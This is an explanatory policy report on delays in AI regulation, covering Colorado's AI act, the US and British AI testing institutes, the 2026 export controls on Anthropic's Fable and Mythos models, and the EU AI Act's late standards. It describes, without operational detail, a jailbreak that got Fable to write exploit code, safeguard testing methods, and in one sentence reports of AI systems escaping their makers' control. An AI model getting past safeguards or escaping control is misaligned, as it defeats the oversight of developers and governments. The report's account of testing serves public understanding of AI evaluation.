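A lack of guidance explains little of the delay. NIST's framework was almost 16 months old when the act passed, and ISO 42001 was five months old. The attorney general could have written rules, but the act did not depend on them.

Business objections explain much more. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes several years of negotiation between people who wanted more consumer protection and people who worried about the cost, with many in the technology industry warning that companies would avoid doing business in Colorado. Polis shared some of these doubts from the day he signed.

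Federal pressure came after Colorado had begun to reconsider its act. President Biden was still in office when Polis first asked for changes, and Colorado's regular 2025 session had ended before the US House voted that May for a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban 99 to 1. President Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025 that singled out Colorado's as an example, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to challenge the act. Both came after the first postponement, though they may help explain why the replacement cut so much. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also lists the European Union's agreement to delay its own AI law among the causes. That agreement came in May 2026, two months after the working group published its proposal, so it can have done little more than reassure legislators.

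Missing guidance became a problem once Colorado stopped relying on NIST's framework. The attorney general published interim draft rules for the new law on 6 October 2026, twelve weeks before the law was due to take effect. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked that companies get at least twelve months after the final rules come out. The attorney general's office has offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw objects that this promise does not bind future enforcement. The FTC's policy statement on age checks has the same weakness.

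The Chamber would probably have asked for more time whatever the rules contained, but the objection is reasonable. If Colorado had kept its first start date, companies would have had more than 20 months to prepare, using a framework that was already public. Under the new law they may get a few weeks with the final text. The new law will take effect 31 months after Polis signed the original.

### Texas and the federal government

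Texas also borrowed from NIST in its Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law bans a short list of intentional misuses, such as developing AI to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A company can escape liability if it discovers a violation through an internal review while substantially complying with the most recent version of NIST's generative AI supplement, or with another recognised framework. Few companies are likely to need this defence, because the state has to prove intent. The intent requirement may also explain why the Texas law has survived, since a company that never meant to discriminate had much more to fear from Colorado's duty of reasonable care.

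The *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a House bill from March, would require federal agencies to use NIST's risk management framework. An earlier proposal (U.S. Congress, 2025) defined the framework as NIST's 2023 document "or any successor document", so agencies would have moved to each new edition without another vote.

### What borrowing saves and what it costs

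Relying on NIST's framework saves legislators time. NIST took 25 months to write it, with help from 240 organisations, and Colorado's legislators used it to pass their bill in weeks. Many companies already followed the framework, and a law that rewards what careful companies already do adds little to their compliance costs. In June 2025 Bhavin Shah, chief executive of the AI company Moveworks, told a House committee that NIST's standards were "actually pretty good" and that his company followed many of the recommendations, News From The States reported.

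A legislature that refers to the latest version of the framework can also avoid the trouble OSHA has had with outdated workplace standards. A federal agency that incorporates an outside standard into a regulation can adopt only a specific edition and must act again to adopt the next. Legislatures have more freedom, although courts in some states have ruled that lawmakers may not adopt another body's future changes in advance.

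When a state law automatically adopts NIST's updates, its effect depends on who writes them. Under the 2024 wording of Colorado's law against AI discrimination, if NIST had finished the White House's edits, they would have altered the terms of a legal defence without a vote by anyone in Colorado. An administration opposed to the law could have removed the advice on diversity from the text that companies used to comply with it. The damage would have been limited, because the duty of reasonable care would have stayed and companies could have used other frameworks, including any the attorney general designated. A state that relied on NIST alone would be more exposed.

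Ohio's law handles updates more carefully by allowing businesses a year to conform after a framework's publisher issues a final revision. That gives companies time to adjust and legislators time to react if they dislike the change.

The larger cost is legal rather than political. NIST wrote the framework to help willing organisations think about risk, so a court would struggle to decide whether a reluctant one had complied. The employer that interviews women at 70 percent of the men's rate could show a judge complete records and a written policy of tolerating rates as low as 65 percent. The attorney general could reply that no reasonable employer would choose that threshold, and the framework would not settle the dispute. Borrowing a NIST framework works better where the legal test is whether a company has a process, as in Ohio, than where the test is a result such as fair treatment. Colorado's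 act used both tests.

### Did the deadline make NIST finish?

NIST's record since 2021 allows a rough comparison between tasks that came with a date and tasks that did not.

| Task | Ordered by | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management framework | Congress, January 2021 | Two years | Published 25 days after the two years ended |
| Generative AI supplement | President Biden, October 2023 | 270 days | Published on day 270 |
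| Periodic updates to the framework | Congress, January 2021 | None | No new version by August 2026 |
| Removal of three subjects | White House, July 2025 | None | Still in progress in August 2026 |

NIST finished the two tasks that had deadlines on time or nearly so, but by August 2026 it had not finished either of the two without deadlines. The supplement is the strongest evidence that deadlines mattered, because NIST finished it on exactly the last day, which is unlikely to have happened by chance. OSHA, the Copyright Office and the FTC showed the same tendency.

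Four tasks are too few to prove much, and they differ in more than whether they had deadlines. Work that someone in power wants soon is more likely to get a deadline, and two years was a realistic time to write a voluntary document. Revising the framework is also politically awkward for NIST. Congress required regular updates but set no date for the first. In 2023, NIST gave itself until 2028 to hold a formal review with outside experts, which would be reasonable for a standard on weights and measures but is slow for a fast-changing technology.

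## The American and British AI safety institutes and the release of Claude Mythos

NIST also houses the American AI safety institute, which can assess a model in weeks. Britain has a larger one. In the spring and summer of 2026 the American government blocked two new models and delayed a third, and its testing office had little influence on the decisions.

### Two institutes since 2023

Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute in November 2023, the month of an international summit on the subject at Bletchley Park. The British institute grew out of a taskforce that ministers had started earlier that year. The American one became part of NIST, and in August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their major models before release. The two institutes also agreed to share research and testing.

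Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. The week before the American change, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people wanted somewhere to have a model checked, and that "we're not going to regulate it", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He also directed CAISI to focus more on national security and foreign models. In the autumn of 2026, after President Trump's order on the term "super intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

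The testing agreements survived the change of administration. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new ones with Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to UPI's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight* (2026). The administration had also renegotiated the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Later that month the Commerce Department removed its web section on the new agreements without explanation, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* in Transformer, an AI policy publication.

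### What the institutes test and what they cannot do

According to its official NIST web page, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) leads unclassified tests of AI abilities that could threaten national security, such as hacking or help with biological and chemical weapons.

To test a model's hacking ability, evaluators typically give it software with known flaws and the tools a human attacker would use, then count the flaws it finds and exploits. The score depends heavily on the set-up, so evaluators have to try several. They also read the model's written reasoning, sometimes hundreds of pages, to see whether it solved a problem or just tried every possible answer, and whether a failure came from a badly written question. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, gives this as one reason the work needs skilled staff.

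Evaluators also test safeguards, the training and filters meant to make a model refuse dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a trick that gets past these safeguards. A narrow jailbreak gets one kind of forbidden answer, while a universal one gets the model to help with a whole class of dangerous tasks.

The centre's newest published test, DualChem, covers chemistry. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI, developed it with the centre under a research agreement, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). It has 600 questions that could come from an honest chemist or from someone making a weapon. Scale ran it on about 30 advanced models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. The best answered about 67 percent correctly. The models often identified a question as possibly dangerous and answered it anyway.

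Neither institute can require a company to submit a model, set a pass mark, delay a release or fine anyone. A company that dislikes the findings can release its model the same day. This makes agency delay hard to measure here. CAISI can answer a question in three weeks, but its answer does not change what a company must do unless someone with legal power acts on it.

The British institute has the same formal weakness but more influence in practice. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to other regulators' work. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency, as the institute's interim director.

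### Money and staff

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. CAISI also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, which is why IFP and Transformer both put its 2026 budget at about $15 million. After that period ended, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News in November, gave the centre's budget as $10 million a year.

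Transformer says the British institute has almost six times the American centre's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one. The ratios differ because Transformer uses an American budget of $15 million and the AP uses $10 million, but both imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

| Annual budget | Millions of dollars |
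|---|---|
| CAISI, from Congress, fiscal year 2026 | Up to 10 |
| CAISI, including the loan | About 15 |
| Limit in the AI Security and Innovation Act | 20 |
| IFP's estimate for a minimal CAISI | 26 |
| President's request for fiscal year 2027 | 27 |
| IFP's estimate for a fully equipped CAISI | 84 |
| British institute, implied by the two ratios | 80 to 90 |

IFP reached $84 million by listing the tasks that the White House's AI Action Plan gives CAISI, estimating the staff each would need, and adding the cost of computing, contracts and support. It assumed each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people and leave nothing for computing.

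IFP wants CAISI to have more money, and its estimate assumes that CAISI ought to do everything in the plan. IFP notes that the plan uses the word "should" for what agencies are to do, which does not bind them. But $84 million is about what Britain already spends, out of a much smaller national budget. IFP calculates that CAISI would get $850 million if the United States spent the same share of its budget as Britain does.

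### The arrival of Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. The company kept it from the public and gave it to selected firms, including Amazon and Microsoft, for defensive security work under a programme called Project Glasswing.

In IFP's account, the federal government was largely unprepared, despite more than a year of warnings that AI was nearing this level of hacking ability. The White House hurriedly set up an interagency task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called the heads of banks to an impromptu meeting. Weeks after the release, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure, still could not use Mythos. No law required Anthropic to give federal agencies access.

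CAISI was the obvious office to advise the rest of the government, but that month the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer reports that the administration's hostility towards Anthropic was part of the reason. Around the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials, science and technology office head Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage CAISI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, resigned in July after three months, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026).

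On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of advanced models. The NSA decides when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model", and developers then voluntarily submit it for testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The order gave the central job to agencies that work largely in secret, while CAISI does unclassified tests.

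That month, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a 30 June letter to Kratsios and Cairncross, which his office published in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He supported the NSA's role but wanted CAISI to work alongside it and publish what it could, arguing that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

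### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Fortune (2026) reported that this included Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

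Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the government had learned of their report. They had prompted Fable to find several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it had written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight other models it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the government took Fable away from its users over something they could do with other products.

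The government worried instead that the models could reach the intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, according to the account of Lutnick's letter in Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Outsiders therefore had to judge the decision mainly from Anthropic's description and from reporters who had seen the letter.

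The order's legal basis was also new. The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 export control law and a rule about military intelligence agencies in particular countries, but applied them to every foreign national in the world. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, the department's published opinions had held since 2009 that using software remotely is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests some legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the order went beyond the law.

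On 26 June Lutnick exempted trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored access for a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day.

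Transformer says the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. This matches Mayer Brown's account of an unnamed developer that showed the government its new models and then, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners. The developer announced the limited release on 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos, and called it a "short-term step". OpenAI cooperated voluntarily, without an export order, but a government order had kept a competitor's models offline for two weeks.

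### Who decided

The Commerce Department issued the order, but Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle among people close to the president, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter, seems to have had less influence. Bessent and Wiles later pressed his department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

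CAISI had technical information to offer. Fall received a briefing on the model's abilities, his office seems to have tested the model a few days before Anthropic switched it off, and he later held technical meetings with the company and officials. Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence on what happened. Its account of the internal argument rests partly on anonymous sources and Politico's reporting, so the exact roles are uncertain. However, no other account gives CAISI a larger part in the decision to block the models.

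The tests may have mattered more to ending the controls. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that about the old safeguards, its findings gave little support to the order of 12 June. But this is Anthropic's own summary of CAISI's opinion, and outsiders could not compare it with what the researchers had written because CAISI's public reports were on hold.

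### Tests take weeks, but rules take years

CAISI's work on a Chinese model that summer is a good measure of how fast the agency normally works. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, and NIST (2026) published it on 17 July.

| Step | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI assesses GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 8 July 2026 | 22 days |
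| The government restricts Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 3 days |
| Anthropic adds a new filter and the government lifts the controls | 12 June 2026 | 30 June 2026 | 18 days |
| Scale AI and the centre produce a chemistry test | February 2025 | October 2026 | 20 months |
| Britain promises a law on the most powerful AI models | July 2024 | No law by December 2026 | 29 months so far |

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. By that comparison, anyone could download a model with similar abilities four to six months after the American models came out. One assessment can't show that the gap is steady, but it gives a rough limit on how long a government has to act on a dangerous ability before controls on American companies lose much of their value. All four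 agencies averaged far longer than six months on the rules in GAO's sample.

The delay over Mythos and Fable came much more from a lack of authority than from a lack of expertise. The American government and the British institute had tried to break Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials could have formed a technical opinion on the Amazon report within days. But no law specified what test result would justify blocking a model, who would decide, or how the company could reply. Congress had not asked these questions, so the first of the four intervals, from problem to request, had not ended. The government had no rule to apply when Mythos appeared in April, and in June it used one written for military exports.

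The government had power and used it in three days, but it had no duty to first consult the people who had tested the model. A three-day decision is not obviously better than a slow one. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban chaotic and suggested that it might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

Expertise was also limited. The chemistry test took 20 months, although its builders could use existing models and only had to write and check 600 questions. In their published safety documents, OpenAI lists several weaknesses that the British institute found in GPT-5.6, and Anthropic lists several that it found in Mythos and Fable. Neither company lists any found by CAISI. Companies choose what to put in these documents, and CAISI may have reported problems privately, but the difference is what one would expect from the two institutes' budgets. More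 money would probably improve CAISI's tests without making anyone act on the results.

Anthropic has since proposed part of the missing rule. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it is drafting a common way to score how serious a jailbreak is. The current proposal considers how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure if weaker models can do the same thing. But a company has an interest in giving jailbreaks of its own models low scores, so a public testing body would be a better judge.

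### Why neither institute has a statute

The Biden administration created the American institute without an act of Congress, so any later administration can rename, redirect or close it. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants a law to change that. He has argued that it is unhealthy for each new administration to start its own agency and that testing needs a long-term mission, MeriTalk reported. Kratsios agreed at the same hearing that Congress should write CAISI into law, but he wanted it to concentrate on standards, which he thinks NIST does well, while Obernolte emphasised testing models.

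Obernolte's bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give CAISI a legal basis and change its name again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, while Fable was still switched off, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

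Obernolte himself called $20 million insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. He said nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill. Transformer attributes the problem to a House rule that keeps a bill from authorising more for an agency than the Appropriations Committee's ceiling, which was then $20 million. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's limit on how many technical experts CAISI could hire.

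The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and whether it needs more powers. Some legislators have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, which has supercomputers and national security expertise, because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth. The study would add another wait for expert advice before legislators decide where CAISI belongs and what powers it should have.

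A larger draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would authorise $100 million for CAISI and have it license private auditors. It would also override many state AI laws, a provision most Democrats thought was too broad. Transformer reports that this all but ended the draft's chances in the current Congress. CAISI's money and powers had become tied to the divisive question of overriding state laws, which helps explain why the centre still had no statute despite unanimous support on the committee. In November it was still operating on $10 million, under a name that does not appear in the bill.

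Britain's government promised more than Congress has considered. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's plans for new laws, repeated the aim in softer words. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing commitments legally binding and give the institute more independence from ministers.

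Ministers then postponed the bill, partly to stay close to the Trump administration, which opposed new regulation. In mid-2025 they postponed it again in favor of a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which tied the safety rules to the dispute over training data. Parliament has not passed an AI bill, and the British institute still tests models with their developers' consent.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and neither its tests nor the British institute's were holding up a bill in Congress or Parliament. The politicians were responsible for the delay, as they were with digital replicas after the Copyright Office had reported.

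### Whether voluntary testing works better

Voluntary testing has had successes. Five major American developers had testing agreements with CAISI by May 2026, and the British institute found weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that the companies then published. As with NIST's other work, the lack of enforcement power makes it easier for companies to share what they know. Agreements also change faster than statutes. CAISI renegotiated its first two and added three more companies while Congress was still working on a bill about the center's name and budget.

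Critics can point to how the government handled its voluntary arrangements with AI companies. The usual worry about such arrangements is that companies will withdraw, but in 2026 the government was the less reliable partner. In the three months after Mythos appeared, the administration removed CAISI's head, took down a page about the centre's agreements and paused its reports. The White House could do this without anyone else's approval because the centre had no statutory basis.

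Anthropic let the government and the British institute attack Fable's safeguards for weeks. Despite this cooperation, it then received an order that, by its account, included no specific details of the security concern. Companies now have reason to be more careful about how much they show the government. Anthropic still promised the government's testers earlier access and staff to help them, which suggests that it thinks testing is worthwhile, or that it wants to stay on good terms with a government that can shut off its products.

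In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said "the government should have the ability to block unsafe deployments". It asked for a statutory process with clear and fair rules, based on technical facts. The company has an interest in such a law, because it would also bind competitors. Still, Anthropic had just lost its newest models for 18 days, and it preferred a law that could block them again to a system without one.

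Supporters of voluntary testing have the better argument about access, but their critics are more persuasive about what should happen after a test. A law could address both concerns by specifying who may block a release and on what evidence, while leaving the details of testing to agreements. That would still leave the problem of companies that refuse to take part. CAISI can download and test a Chinese open-weight model without anyone's permission, but it has no way to examine an unreleased American model if its developer refuses.

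### The centre at the end of 2026

The centre has had no permanent head since Fall resigned, and the head of NIST is its acting director. In October the White House planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters. By November staff were reporting informally to the White House, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while supporters hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more attention and money.

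The centre still tests models and publishes some of its work, so the Associated Press goes too far in saying that it has stopped publishing its research. The assessment of GLM-5.2 came out after the pause, and NIST's list of the centre's publications includes a piece on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, released in August. The pause therefore either never covered Chinese models or ended quickly for them. The list also includes advice on preparing for incidents during model training and evaluation, and a draft guide to measuring how much a model helps a user do something dangerous. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Both documents are voluntary, like the rest of NIST's guidance for companies.

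In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By early November his administration had not said how it would check whether they were following the pact.

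## The EU AI Act and its missing technical standards

Unlike Congress and the British Parliament, the European Union has passed a binding AI law, the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and puts its longest list of duties on "high-risk" systems. These include software used in hiring, education, credit, policing and border control, and AI that works as a safety component in products such as toys and medical devices. The duties for hiring software and similar systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but a law that took effect six days earlier postponed them by 16 months. The main official reason was that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

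### How a harmonised standard works

Since 1985, EU product laws have set out "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission, the EU's executive, described the process in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission sends a request to one or more recognised standards organisations. For AI these are CEN and CENELEC, private bodies whose members are European countries' national standards organisations. Their experts write a draft, anyone can comment on it during a public enquiry, and the members vote. The Commission then checks the text against the law and, if it approves, publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

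From then on, a company that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities treat it as complying with the duties the standard covers. The standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't use it must find its own way to show that it meets the law. The presumption gives companies more certainty than the American state laws that refer to NIST's framework. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, calls harmonised standards "the cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance". If the duties start before the standards arrive, each company has to work out alone what the law requires.

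### What a company lacks without one

Article 15 of the act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". The maker's instructions must also include the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

Suppose a company sells software that listens to emergency calls and flags likely cardiac arrests. The company tests it on 10,000 recorded calls, of which 200 were for cardiac arrests. The software flags 180 of the 200 and wrongly flags 490 other calls.

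| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of all calls it classified correctly | 94.9 percent |
| Share of cardiac arrests it caught | 90 percent |
| Share of its flags that were right | 27 percent |

All three figures describe the software's accuracy. The first makes the software look best but is the least useful, since a program that never flagged anything would classify 98 percent of the calls correctly and miss every cardiac arrest. The act does not specify which measure to use, what level is appropriate, or whether test calls from one city are enough for software sold across Europe. The company has to decide, and a regulator who disagrees can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly sales.

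A harmonised standard would settle much of this. The checklist the Commission uses to review drafts says a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and anyone should be able to repeat its tests. The standard probably wouldn't set a single threshold for all systems, because the right level for handling emergency calls would make no sense for marking exams. But the company could show that it had measured the right thing in an accepted way.

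### Three years of drafting

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the act. The Commission formally requested the standards on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. Governments and the European Parliament were still negotiating the act, so the experts began work on duties whose wording could change. In 2025 the Commission replaced the request with one based on the final law.

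The Commission wanted the standards by the end of April 2025, then moved the deadline to August, and the committee missed both dates. That April the committee's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), coordinated by the European Trade Union Confederation, told readers to expect delays. Late in the year the draft standard on quality management, the internal procedures a company uses to keep its systems within the law, was in public enquiry. The standards bodies' own news item, CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*, called the standards "long-overdue".

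CEN and CENELEC published that first standard in July 2026, according to *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026). It gained legal effect on 14 October, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, almost 41 months after the Commission's request. The draft on logging, the automatic recording of what a system does, reached public enquiry in the spring, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards office, gives the status of the rest as of July.

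| Subject of the standard | State |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Published July 2026, legal effect from October 2026 |
| Logging | In public enquiry by June 2026 |
| Risk management | In development, July 2026 |
| Transparency and human oversight | In development, July 2026 |
| Quality of datasets | In development, July 2026 |
| Bias | In development, July 2026 |
| Accuracy of computer vision | In development, July 2026 |
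| Cybersecurity | In development, July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | In development, July 2026 |

### Why the committee was late

In a February 2025 interview, Adam Leon Smith, one of the independent experts leading the work on the standards, blamed its complexity for the delay. The experts had to reconcile the protection of fundamental rights with existing international standards, according to *We can't 'timebox' EU's AI standard setting, expert warns* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Smith thought consensus mattered more than a time limit. Product safety standards usually cover things engineers can measure, such as how hot a toaster gets, while the AI Act also protects people from discrimination. In a letter that January, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that including fundamental rights in a product safety law "might appear as a new challenge".

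The committee could not save time by adopting ISO 42001, the international standard that Colorado's first AI law had accepted. The Commission ruled it unsuitable for the act's quality management duty because the standard and the act treat risk differently. ISO 42001 mainly helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives, while the act is about harm to other people.

In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft. They found basic problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* also describes heated debates among hundreds of participating experts over working methods, governance and who could take part.

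The timetable deserves at least as much blame, because legislators chose a start date that the people writing the standards were never likely to meet. European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), and the Commission had allowed 23 months for a new subject. Smith compares the delay with those in other industries, noting that the revision of one cement standard has taken more than a decade and that AI may be a little harder to standardise. Before the EU had harmonised standards for certain cybersecurity duties, nearly all the manufacturers affected had to plan for an expensive outside assessment. Compared with the system's past record, the AI committee was fairly quick.

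### Late guidance and missing regulators

The Commission also missed the act's 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, which a company has to know before it needs any standard. In late January Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, warned of a delay, saying the guidance had to provide legal certainty, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Officials also wanted time to incorporate comments from companies and others, and Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* counted this as the second missed deadline. The Commission released a draft for consultation on 19 May, according to Duball, in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. That was 75 days before the duties were due to begin.

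The EU's member states were late as well. They had until August 2025 to name the national authorities that would enforce the act. A trade group for small technology companies later reported that only eight of the 27 had clearly done so (European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs*). Several states still hadn't named theirs in early 2026. Naming a regulator doesn't require hundreds of experts to agree, so technical difficulty can't excuse this part of the delay.

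### How the delay became law

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the act. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, the duties would begin after the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available. Companies making stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, would have six months from that confirmation, and companies putting AI into regulated products would have twelve. If the confirmation never came, the duties would start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products.

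The Council, which represents national governments, agreed in March 2026 to use those two backstop dates as fixed start dates. Five days later the responsible committees in Parliament voted the same way by 101 to 9. The EU's institutions reached a deal on 7 May, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later.

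| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Under the Commission's version, if officials had confirmed the standards in March 2027, a company selling hiring software would have had only six months' notice to comply by September. With a fixed date, it already knows that it has until December 2027. Legislators gave up the possibility of an earlier start for that certainty, but an earlier start was unlikely because nearly all the standards were unfinished.

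A fixed date also improves the committee's incentives. If the duties wait for the standards, companies that want more time gain from slow drafting, up to the backstop, whereas with a fixed date, a late standard mostly hurts the companies that would have used it. However, the EU has already moved one fixed date, 2 August 2026, so companies may reasonably doubt that the next one is firmer.

Business groups disagreed about whether the Act's duties should start on fixed dates or depend on when the standards were ready. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for the fixed dates that legislators adopted. Telecommunications companies wanted the duties to start a year after the standards were in place. SMEunited, a small-business association, wanted to keep the link to standards and official guidance. The European DIGITAL SME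 Alliance proposed giving small companies at least six months after all the standards, guidance and supervised test programmes were ready. It argued that small developers, unlike large ones, can't pay compliance teams to guess what a regulator will accept. Small companies have the best case for the link, but without a final deadline it would let a private standards committee postpone the law indefinitely.

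Article 41 of the act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself when standards are late or inadequate, and a company that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows the standards. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay but was not planning to use this power. It wanted to support the committee, whose work reflects a consensus of industry and other groups, and offered guidance to fill the gaps. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

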